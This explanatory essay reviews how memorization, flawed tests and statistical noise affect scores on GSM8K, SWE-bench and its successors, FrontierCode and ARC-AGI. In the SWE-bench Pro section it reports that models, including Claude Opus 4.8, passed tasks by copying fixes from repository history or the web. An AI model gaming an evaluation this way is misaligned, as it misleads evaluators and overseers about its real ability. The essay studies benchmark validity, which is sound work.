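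Cobbe et al. estimated from the scores of GPT-3 models of several sizes that a model fine-tuned on GSM8K alone would need about 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to reach 80%, some 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. They called this extrapolation naive. To avoid needing such a large model, they proposed adding a second model, the *verifier*, which scores 100 candidate solutions and picks the best one. This helped about as much as making the original model 30 times larger.

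*TinyGSM* (2023) used GPT-3.5 to write a large set of problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions in Python. Training on these raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 44.6% to 68.2%, and adding a verifier took small models past 80%. The 2021 estimate had assumed a training set of 7,500 problems, whereas TinyGSM covered the same kind of problem much more densely.

By late 2024 the best models had almost no room left to improve on GSM8K. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) lists scores of 95.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 95.1% and 94.9% for o1-mini and o1-preview, two early reasoning models. The highest and lowest of these scores differ by four of the 1,319 test problems. Some of the remaining errors may be due to faulty problems, since Cobbe and colleagues estimated that just under 2% of the problems contain serious mistakes.

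### Three explanations for a right answer

A model that solves a word problem may have *stored the problem*, meaning that it saw this problem or a near copy in training and reproduces the answer. It may have *stored the type of problem*, meaning that it learned a recipe from many similar problems, such as "halve the number, then add", and applies it to anything that looks similar. Or it may be able to *carry out the procedure*, meaning that it works out from the text which quantities matter and how they are related, then does the arithmetic. One model may do different things on different problems.

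Altered copies of a question can help distinguish these explanations. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives an example of a training problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. The table shows what each explanation predicts for this problem and three altered versions.

| Version | Right answer | Stored the problem | Stored the type | Carries out the procedure |
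|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Omar sells pens instead | 72 | 72, if the text is still close enough | 72 | 72 |
| 86 friends in April instead of 48 | 129 | wrong, perhaps 72 | 129 | 129 |
| Added: "Five of the May clips were slightly smaller" | 72 | 72 | probably 67 | 72 |

Changing the numbers in a problem reveals whether a model has memorized that problem, but not whether it has memorized the type of problem or learned the procedure for solving it. Adding an irrelevant sentence can distinguish these two cases. In most school problems, a phrase like "five of them were" calls for a subtraction, so a model that relies on the problem type may subtract when it shouldn't. The added sentence alone would not detect a model that had memorized the problem, because the memorized answer is still correct. Experimenters therefore change the numbers as well.

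Neither change tests understanding alone. Larger numbers cause more arithmetic errors, even when every step of the plan is right. A solver who understands the problem perfectly may assume that the extra sentence is there for a reason. A model trained on thousands of problems with irrelevant sentences would have a stored type for those too.

The meaning of a GSM8K score therefore depends on how developers trained the model. Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that the same benchmark can support different conclusions about systems with different optimization histories, and he uses GSM8K as one example. A score of 80% from a small model trained intensively on imitation GSM8K problems is weaker evidence of general mathematical ability than the same score from a model with no such training.

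### GSM1k: new problems of the same difficulty

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied to GSM8K the method Recht and colleagues had used for ImageNet. They paid people to write a new test, GSM1k, without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a specified number of steps. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed checks that included a second person solving the problem independently. The researchers then kept 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

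"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" reports several checks that its new test, GSM1k, is as hard as GSM8K. Nineteen people looked at sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k. A sample this small could miss a moderate difference. But GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data are older than GSM8K and so could not have included it, also did about equally well on both tests.

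The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems. For a model that scores around 80%, chance could produce a difference of about 3 percentage points between tests of this size, so the largest drops are real. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better. In the ImageNet experiment, all the models lost a similar amount, which could mean that the new photographs were harder, but harder problems would not explain why the drop on GSM1k depends on who built the model.

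Memorizing GSM8K accounts for part of this. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability that each model assigned to the GSM8K test problems and found that it had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the size of the model's drop. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, however, had one of the largest drops despite assigning the test problems a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with synthetic data on solution steps, which may have conveyed GSM8K's lines of reasoning without the problems themselves. The Llemma models, whose public training data contain a few GSM8K problems, assigned the test problems a high probability but had almost no drop.

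Even the models with large drops solved many new problems. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still got more than half of GSM1k right, so memorized problems cannot explain most of its correct answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a strong enough model learns a general ability to solve such problems, even if GSM8K was in its training data. They cite Mistral Large, the only Mistral model without a drop, because the company seems unlikely to have removed GSM8K from the training data of its largest model alone. But GSM1k's writers worked from GSM8K examples, so a model that had memorized GSM8K's problem types could do well on both.

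### GSM-Symbolic: new names, numbers and clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, instead turned 100 existing GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They added conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a total to divide evenly. Filling each template 50 times gave 50 versions of a 100-question test, which they gave to 25 models with eight worked examples before each question.

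They also made harder versions by adding one or two clauses that change the answer. One template is about the cost of a 60-minute phone call when the price per minute drops after 10 minutes. The first harder version adds another price drop after 25 minutes, and the second also adds a discount on bills over $10. Another set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that should not change the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the models.

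| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | One clause more | Two clauses more | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

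When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names in the problems, accuracy stayed close to the original score. Changing the numbers lowered it more. They concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

The drops from new numbers are too small to support such a broad conclusion. Gemma2-9b-it fell by 8 points, so even if memorization caused the whole drop, it would explain only about 8 of the 87 problems the model had solved. Extra clauses had a much larger effect on the small models. But longer problems have more steps that can go wrong, and they would be harder for people too.

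### Whether the drops exceed chance

A score on 100 problems is imprecise. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts 2025) treats each answer as a biased coin flip, correct with probability *p*, so the number of correct answers among *N* questions has variance *Np*(1 − *p*). For a model that gets 87 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 92%. Gemma2-9b-it's score of 79.1% on the altered problems is just inside that interval.

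Testing each model this way, Ivanova and colleagues found no significant difference for 21 of the 25. Three did significantly worse on the altered problems and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. Two of these four results may be based on copying errors in the results table of *GSM-Symbolic*. Llama3-8b has exactly the same score on the altered problems as its instruction-tuned version, although the two are 13 points apart on the originals. Gemma-7b, one of the three that did worse, also has the same score as its tuned version, despite a 17-point difference on the originals. When Ivanova and colleagues compared groups of seven unrelated models, however, they found weak evidence of an overall decline.

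They also noticed that the altered problems could be harder. In *GSM-Symbolic*'s example template, the original problem has 62 toys, but the altered versions have between 100 and 500. They estimated that the larger numbers alone would reduce Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three calculations right from 86.6% to 82.1%. This 4.5-point drop is most of the 5.9 points the model lost across all the templates, but the estimate is based on only one template.

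In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the coin-flip model. They argue that a solver that truly understands a problem should get every renamed copy right, so any variation among copies is a sign of weakness. Gemma2-9b sometimes failed on renamed copies of problems it had solved. They add that a schoolchild with real understanding would not vary like this, but report no test of schoolchildren. The people who tried GSM1k solved new problems under time pressure, so their results do not show how people would do on altered copies.

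Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and compared each original problem with its own variants. This is more sensitive than comparing overall averages, because some templates are harder than others. For each model, they fitted an equation for the probability *p* of a correct answer:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_t + b\,v + c\,\gamma, \qquad \gamma=\sum_{n}\log_{10} n$$

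Here *a<sub>t</sub>* is how easy template *t* is for the model, and *v* is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant, so *b* measures the effect of altering the problem. The term γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question. It is 1.68 for the Natalia problem with 48 friends and would be 2.68 with 480.

Altering the problems had a significant effect on 8 of the 20 models without the γ term, but adding the term made the effect non-significant for four of those eight. When Długosz and colleagues had the models write Python code and let a computer do the arithmetic, large numbers stopped mattering as well. The only explanation they could find for Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B was that these models were repeating learned patterns. This fits a check by Mirzadeh and colleagues, in which 98.3% of the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote for the altered problems were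 correct, almost as many as for GSM8K. So the original criticism holds up for a few small models. The 12 models that showed no significant effect without the γ term may still have had a drop too small to detect with 100 templates.

### Irrelevant sentences and what the questioner meant

Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on problems with irrelevant clauses, so chance cannot explain the drop. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190. Llama3-8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185, as we would expect if they were matching the problem to a stored type.

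*System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) describes a similar earlier result. A 2023 test called GSM-IC added one distracting sentence to each of 100 GSM8K problems, which lowered accuracy, especially when the sentence was on the same topic as the problem.

One objection is that the test measures how a model guesses the questioner's intention. People don't usually mention that five kiwis were small unless it matters, so a solver might reasonably conclude those five shouldn't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to separate such details from truly irrelevant ones. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 usable clauses and GPT-5.5 sort them. Only 117 passed as truly irrelevant, such as a remark about unpaid leave someone took in an earlier month.

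They tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. With all 945 clauses, the drop was close to the one in the original paper. With the 117, it was between 0 and 2 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. They used the 2024 version of GPT-4o, so newer training cannot explain why its drop disappeared. Some of its errors in the original experiment probably came from reasonable readings of unclear questions.

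However, a language model sorted out the ambiguous clauses, so it may have discarded the sentences that mislead language models. For example, it rejected a remark that the same bags held 8 kilograms last season, which most people would probably ignore. A second model sorted the clauses differently and kept 36% of them instead of 12%, but the drops were still small enough to be due to chance. No people judged the clauses, and with only 117 questions, a real drop of 3 or 4 points could go unnoticed.

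Two of the original results are also hard to explain as reasonable readings of the question. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at listed prices, which were 10% lower last year, and the question is how much he should pay now. o1-preview took 10% off every price. Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried putting eight worked solutions before each question, all of which correctly ignored an irrelevant clause. This should have made the intention clear, yet Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. The small models of 2024 therefore seem to have had real difficulty with irrelevant information, while the evidence against GPT-4o is much weaker.

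### What remains in the models of 2025 and 2026

Even in 2024, changing the names and numbers made no measurable difference to the performance of GPT-4o or o1-mini, and o1-preview did as well with two extra clauses as with none. In the 2026 re-test, Claude Opus 4.6 had no significant trouble with clauses that passed the filter. The tendency to use ambiguous extra information is the only weakness reported in *GSM-Symbolic* that clearly remains in a 2026 model, and it is debatable whether that is a failure of reasoning.

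*CogMath* (2025) describes versions of GSM8K problems with changes that go beyond new names and numbers. Some ask the solver to work backward from the answer. Others scramble the words until the problem makes no sense, and the right response is to call it unsolvable. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did best of the models tested, but it still did worse on the altered versions than on the ordinary GSM8K problems.

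*Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) tested five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, on both standard problems and ones with no sensible answer. The models solved 86% to 100% of the standard problems. The reasoning model o3 gave an acceptable answer in all 240 of its attempts at 48 problems from mathematics education, but it produced an ordinary numerical solution to 29% of the nonsensical problems. Like the models that subtracted the small kiwis, it treated these problems as if they had an answer and every number in them was there to be used. Both conditions nearly always hold in GSM8K, so a model can reach the top of the benchmark without ever checking them.

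## Software engineering: SWE-bench and its successors

The answer to a GSM8K problem is a single number, so a model that has memorized the number can answer without reasoning. Programming benchmarks seemed less vulnerable to memorization. SWE-bench, released in October 2023, tests whether models can fix real software problems, and a fix counts only if the repaired program works.

### From a bug report to a graded task

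SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task is based on an *issue*, a bug report or feature request that the project's developers have since resolved. One issue concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites, whose login code searched the database even when there was no username to look up. A developer fixed this with two lines that stop the login code early if the username or password is missing.

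The model gets the text of the issue and a copy of the project's code (its *repository*) from just before the fix. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, points out that a maintainer of the project would start from the same material. The model then writes a *patch*, which is a set of changes to the code. A grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen:

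- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and should pass once someone resolves the issue. The project's developers wrote them to accompany their own fix.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests already passed before the fix and should still pass, which shows that the patch has not broken anything else.

The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Training data may include the fixes for SWE-bench issues, because the issues, the fixes and the discussions about them were all public, and AI companies train their models on code from GitHub. Memory had seemed less useful on SWE-bench than on a quiz because a patch may change several places in a project with hundreds of files, and a vague recollection of the fix won't make the tests pass. The tests also accept patches that look nothing like the original, at least in principle.

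In October 2023, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks. Some tasks were unfair because the issue was too vague or the tests rejected correct fixes. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company worked with software engineers in 2024 to review 1,699 tasks and kept the 500 that passed. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard version. The leading score on it rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and Paul's *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* gives a later score of 93.9%. Claude 2's score is not strictly comparable with these because it includes the tasks the reviewers removed.

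### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic for memorization. The models received only the project's name and the text of the issue, and had to give the exact path of a file that needed changing without seeing any of the project's files. The repository for a Verified task contains about 760 Python files on average.

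Liang and colleagues ran the same experiment on other SWE-bench tasks, on mostly newer issues from the same 12 projects, and on issues from seven popular projects outside the benchmark, including NumPy and PyTorch. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The averages come from the values in the paper's chart.

| Source of the issues | Average of ten models | OpenAI's o3 | o3, if the issue names no file |
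|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67 | 76 | 70 |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 64 | 69 | 63 |
| Mostly newer issues, same projects | 50 | 59 | 50 |
| Seven outside projects | 50 | 55 | 47 |

The models also did fairly well on the outside projects, so a correct answer does not by itself show that a model has memorized the task. A model that knows how NumPy is organized can often guess which file a bug is in. The extra 17 points on Verified are more suspicious, and Liang and colleagues attribute them partly to memory of particular issues and partly to familiarity with the 12 projects. Their results better support memory of particular issues, because the models did no better on newer issues from the 12 projects than on issues from other projects.

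The outside issues may also have been harder for other reasons. For example, it is harder to name the right file in a larger project, and the paper gives the average number of files for Verified but not for the outside projects.

In a second, more direct experiment, Liang and colleagues showed eight models the code just before each place that the original fix had changed and asked them to continue it, without telling them about the bug. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage word for word in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and the lowest rate among the eight models was 11.7%. Some of these passages are probably short enough to guess, and the experiment did not test projects outside the benchmark for comparison.

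### Why a flawed test rewards memory

In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 Verified tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. In 18.8%, they checked for behavior the issue did not mention, and 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

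One task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The original fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests require a function with that name, even though the name does not appear in the issue. A correct solution that uses another name will fail, but a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the right one.

OpenAI found signs of this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly specify. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

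The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The rate in the whole benchmark is probably lower, and Epoch AI had earlier judged it to be relatively low. Even so, the 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. If passing them requires inside knowledge, a model that hasn't memorized the fixes can score at most 83.6%. A model that scores 93.9% fails only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82. It may have memorized the missing details or guessed them from the project's naming conventions, or the reviewers may have been wrong to consider some tasks nearly impossible. To the extent that memorization explains these passes, score differences between the top models reflect what they saw in training.

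OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks, for up to 15 turns each. All three could recite parts of some fixes. GPT-5.2 reproduced the two-line Django login fix from the task's ID number and a fragment of its description. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for another task, with the correct line numbers, from the ID number alone. These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not report how often the models recited fixes, so the number of tasks they had seen is unknown.

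### Renaming everything in the repository

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how much familiarity contributes to the scores. Their method is similar to the one used to make altered copies of GSM8K. They kept the bug and the tests the same but reworded the issue, renamed the project's files and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, for example), reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same.

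| Model | Original repository | New names only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

(Gemini's results are for the 300 tasks that showed the strongest signs of memorization.)

Rewording the issue made almost no difference, while new names hurt performance the most. The models also spent much longer looking for the right place in the code. On one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones to produce the same patch.

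The new names may themselves make the tasks harder. `QuerySet` suggests a set of query results, whereas `LedgerSuite` is misleading and might confuse a human programmer too. To test this, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on 110 issues that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both before and after the changes, which suggests that the changes alone do not make a task much harder. But if the model had lost about a quarter of its score, as it did on Verified, it would have solved 14 or 15 of the new tasks, and chance could easily hide a difference of four or five.

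All four models kept at least about three quarters of their score, so most of it did not depend on familiar names and layout. The changes leave the idea behind each fix intact, so the models might still have memorized that.

Results on private code also suggest that models can do more than recall public fixes. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes 65 tasks from the data company's own repositories, with hidden tests like those in SWE-bench. Snowflake's own agent did best, solving 62 of the tasks at least once in three attempts, which is an easier standard than solving them in a single attempt.

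### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes two measures meant to prevent contamination. The public tasks come from projects with *copyleft* licenses, which require anyone who distributes software based on the code to share it on the same terms. Scale Labs expected this to discourage companies from training on the code. Other tasks come from startups' private code. Experts also added a list of requirements to each task, which should have left fewer details unstated.

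At launch, the best models solved about 23% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, compared with more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified. Paul reports later scores of 93.9% on Verified and 77.8% on Pro, and says the models kept their ranking. Models also kept their ranking when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that the leading score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company then audited this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents reviewed them and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers working separately, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the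 benchmark.

Many of the flaws were the same as in Verified, including tests that demanded unstated details. But some tests were too weak to reject incomplete fixes. The engineers judged this the most common flaw for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. Overly strict tests lower scores but weak tests raise them, so the 30% estimate does not mean that a model could score at most 70% without cheating.

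OpenAI has an interest in these verdicts because its models compete on the benchmarks it audits. It also used o3's failures to choose which Verified tasks to examine. But it published evidence that its own models had seen Verified tasks, and it withdrew its advice about Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outside audit of all of Pro posted on LessWrong, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable as written. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it does not count tests that are too easy to pass.

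Models had also passed some tasks by copying the fix from the repository's history of changes, which a copy of the repository can include. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro because some models did this.

Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, relays a similar finding from Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding models. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the fix in the repository's history or on the web for 63% of the tasks it solved, or about 55% of all tasks. When Cursor blocked both sources, its score fell by only 14 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix.

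### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Even a sound test checks only whether a program behaves correctly. A project's maintainers also care whether a patch is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated code alone. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, describes an experiment on how much this matters. A PR, or *pull request*, is a proposed change, and to *merge* it is to accept it into the project.

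METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches without being told who or what had written them. They reviewed 47 of the original human patches and 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of the model patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests. The human patches had all been merged years before, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time.

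METR used this figure, 68%, as the baseline. If maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, the model scores 50%, because 34 is half of 68. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than those from the automated tests, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, but others broke other code or did not fix the problem.

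With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%. Even at 55%, the average gap would be about 16 points, so the main result does not depend on the exact baseline. METR found weaker evidence that models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard. That difference was indistinguishable from noise when METR included only the models that had been the best at their release.

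The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. This finding can be reconciled with OpenAI's audit. A test that requires a specific function name wrongly rejects a patch only if the patch is otherwise correct, and most of these patches had real faults. OpenAI had also selected tasks that a model stronger than some of METR's had repeatedly failed.

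METR does not claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems.

### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, based its benchmark FrontierCode on the maintainer's standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. A patch scores zero if it fails any *blocker*, a criterion that a maintainer would require it to meet before accepting it. Otherwise, its score depends on how many criteria it meets, with important ones weighted more heavily.

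Several grading methods address the flaws in SWE-bench:

- A language model adjusts the hidden tests to fit the names and error messages in the patch, so that a correct solution does not fail because of a different function name.
- If the agent writes its own tests, the grader runs them on the old code, where they should fail. A test that passes there cannot detect the bug.
- Automatic checks limit which files the patch may change and how large it may be.
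- A language model judges readability and style against written instructions.

One task involves creating a function called `LOG_WARNING` and using it for every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user would see the same text, but if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, the warning would be split between two places. The maintainer had classed this as a problem that must be fixed before the code could be merged.

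The task description does not mention multi-line warnings, so FrontierCode also penalizes models for missing unstated requirements. Lu and colleagues do this deliberately, to test whether an agent can work out what a maintainer wants. A careful programmer could infer the rule about warnings from the function's purpose, but nobody could infer the name `get_annotation`. Many requirements will fall between these two. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches their own projects had once accepted, and *Introducing FrontierCode* gives no score for human programmers, so it is unclear how close to 100% a good one would get.

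In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led FrontierCode with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. A later version, 1.1, gives a score of zero to any run that looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. On 27 October 2026, Cognition released version 2.0, with larger tasks from more projects. The original developers' solutions change 89% more lines on average than in 1.1. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares six models on both versions.

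| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The six models were within 8 points of each other on version 1.1 but are almost 22 points apart on 2.0. Five kept the same order, but Cognition's own SWE-2 fell from third place to last. Cognition may have trained it on tasks that resembled those in 1.1, or larger tasks may be harder for it.

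Cognition has a stake in the results because it trains its own coding models and, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), uses Claude models, which also appear in the ranking, inside Devin. However, it published the poor result of its own model, SWE-2, which counts against the suspicion that it designed version 2.0 to favor that model.

Artificial Analysis (2026), which has added FrontierCode 2.0 to its index of model ability, ran the 132 tasks three times each with its own harness. Opus 5.5 scored 46% and Astra 42%, close to Cognition's figures. Both evaluations used the same criteria, so their agreement confirms the scores but not the quality of the criteria. Lu and colleagues say that the first version produced 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks, but elsewhere in their announcement they use the 81% only for wrongly accepted patches, compared with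 SWE-bench Pro. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders cannot audit them as they audited Pro.

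## Abstract puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The internet offers almost unlimited practice material for school mathematics and programming. In 2019, Chollet published a benchmark designed so that practice would not help. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which its organizers later renamed ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on colored grids. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. Until 2024, no single program solved more than about a third of the private puzzles. AI systems have since outscored the average person on both ARC-AGI-1 and a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. It is unclear how much practice contributed to these results.

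### Buying skill with knowledge or data

Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill at any known task without making it better at handling new ones. One way is to build in knowledge of the task. In the 1970s, many researchers thought that chess required the full range of rational thought. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but its methods were useless beyond similar board games. Skill at chess is good evidence of general ability in a person, because nobody is born knowing the game, but a machine may have acquired that skill in a way that works for nothing else.

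The other way is to add training data. Chollet describes the extreme case of this knowledge coverage, a table that responds to each new situation with the action stored for the most similar situation it contains. With enough entries, the table could play any video game, but its ability to generalize would never improve, because new entries only reduce the distance between each situation and the nearest stored one.

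He therefore defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, or how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into skill at new tasks. At the center of his formula is a ratio, calculated for each task:

$$\frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

All three quantities refer to the shortest computer program that performs the task well enough:

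- *Priors* are the share of that program that the system already contains before it starts learning.
- *Experience* is the relevant new information the system receives while learning, relative to the program's length.
- *Generalization difficulty* is the share of the program that would still be missing if one had both the initial system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. It is zero if nothing in the test requires going beyond these.

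The full formula multiplies this ratio by the required skill level and the value of the task, then averages over the ways training might go and a chosen range of tasks. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task, and both have a difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.2. If one needs experience of 0.4 and the other 1.0, their ratios are 1.0 and 0.5, so the first counts as twice as intelligent on that task. A program with the rule for addition built in scores zero at addition because it has nothing left to learn.

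Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that the shortest program's length depends on the programming language, so the choice of language can greatly change the difficulty. If the missing part has length 1 and the whole program has length 100, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that adds a million to every length, it is 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, or almost 1. Using one language for all comparisons would solve this problem, but no procedure can compute the shortest length in general, or even approximate it to within a fixed margin. Gurevich still likes the verbal definition and regards the mathematics as inspiration for it.

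### One puzzle, and what the score leaves out

In one of Chollet's puzzles, each example has a starting grid with a red object and a blue object, and a finished grid in which the red object has moved toward the blue one until they touch. The solver then gets a new starting grid and must choose the size of the finished grid and the color of every cell, and the answer is wrong if even one cell is wrong.

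A typical puzzle has about three examples, on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colors. Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, where each digit stands for a color. Chollet made 1,000 puzzles, most of them by hand, because a developer might have reverse-engineered a program that generated them. He restricted the rules to what psychologists call *Core Knowledge*, the basic assumptions that people are born with or acquire very early. These concern objects, goal-directed movement, small numbers and simple geometry.

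An ARC score is the share of puzzles a system solves, so it measures skill and leaves out most of Chollet's formula. He acknowledged that ARC does not quantify the generalization difficulty of its puzzles. ARC lists the priors a solver should have, but it cannot measure the ones a system actually has. It controls experience within a puzzle by giving every solver the same few examples, but it does not control what a system trained on beforehand. Chollet hoped to limit such training by choosing puzzles that would be hard to generate more data for.

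He also had no evidence yet that ARC scores predict success at anything else. He warned that the 1,000 puzzles might have enough in common for a shortcut to solve them without intelligence, and he expected public competitions to reveal any such shortcut quickly.

### Searching for a program

Chollet suggested treating each puzzle as a search for a short program:

1. The developer writes a set of basic grid operations, such as finding the largest object, moving an object until it touches another, or changing its color.
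2. The system combines these operations into many candidate programs.
3. It runs each candidate on the puzzle's examples and keeps those that turn every starting grid into the right finished grid.
4. It applies the best remaining programs to the new grid.

According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the winner of the first competition, held on the website Kaggle in 2020, used this method by brute force and solved 20% of the private puzzles. No neural network in that competition scored above 1%, and OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on the public evaluation puzzles. Four years later, the top score had risen only to 33%.

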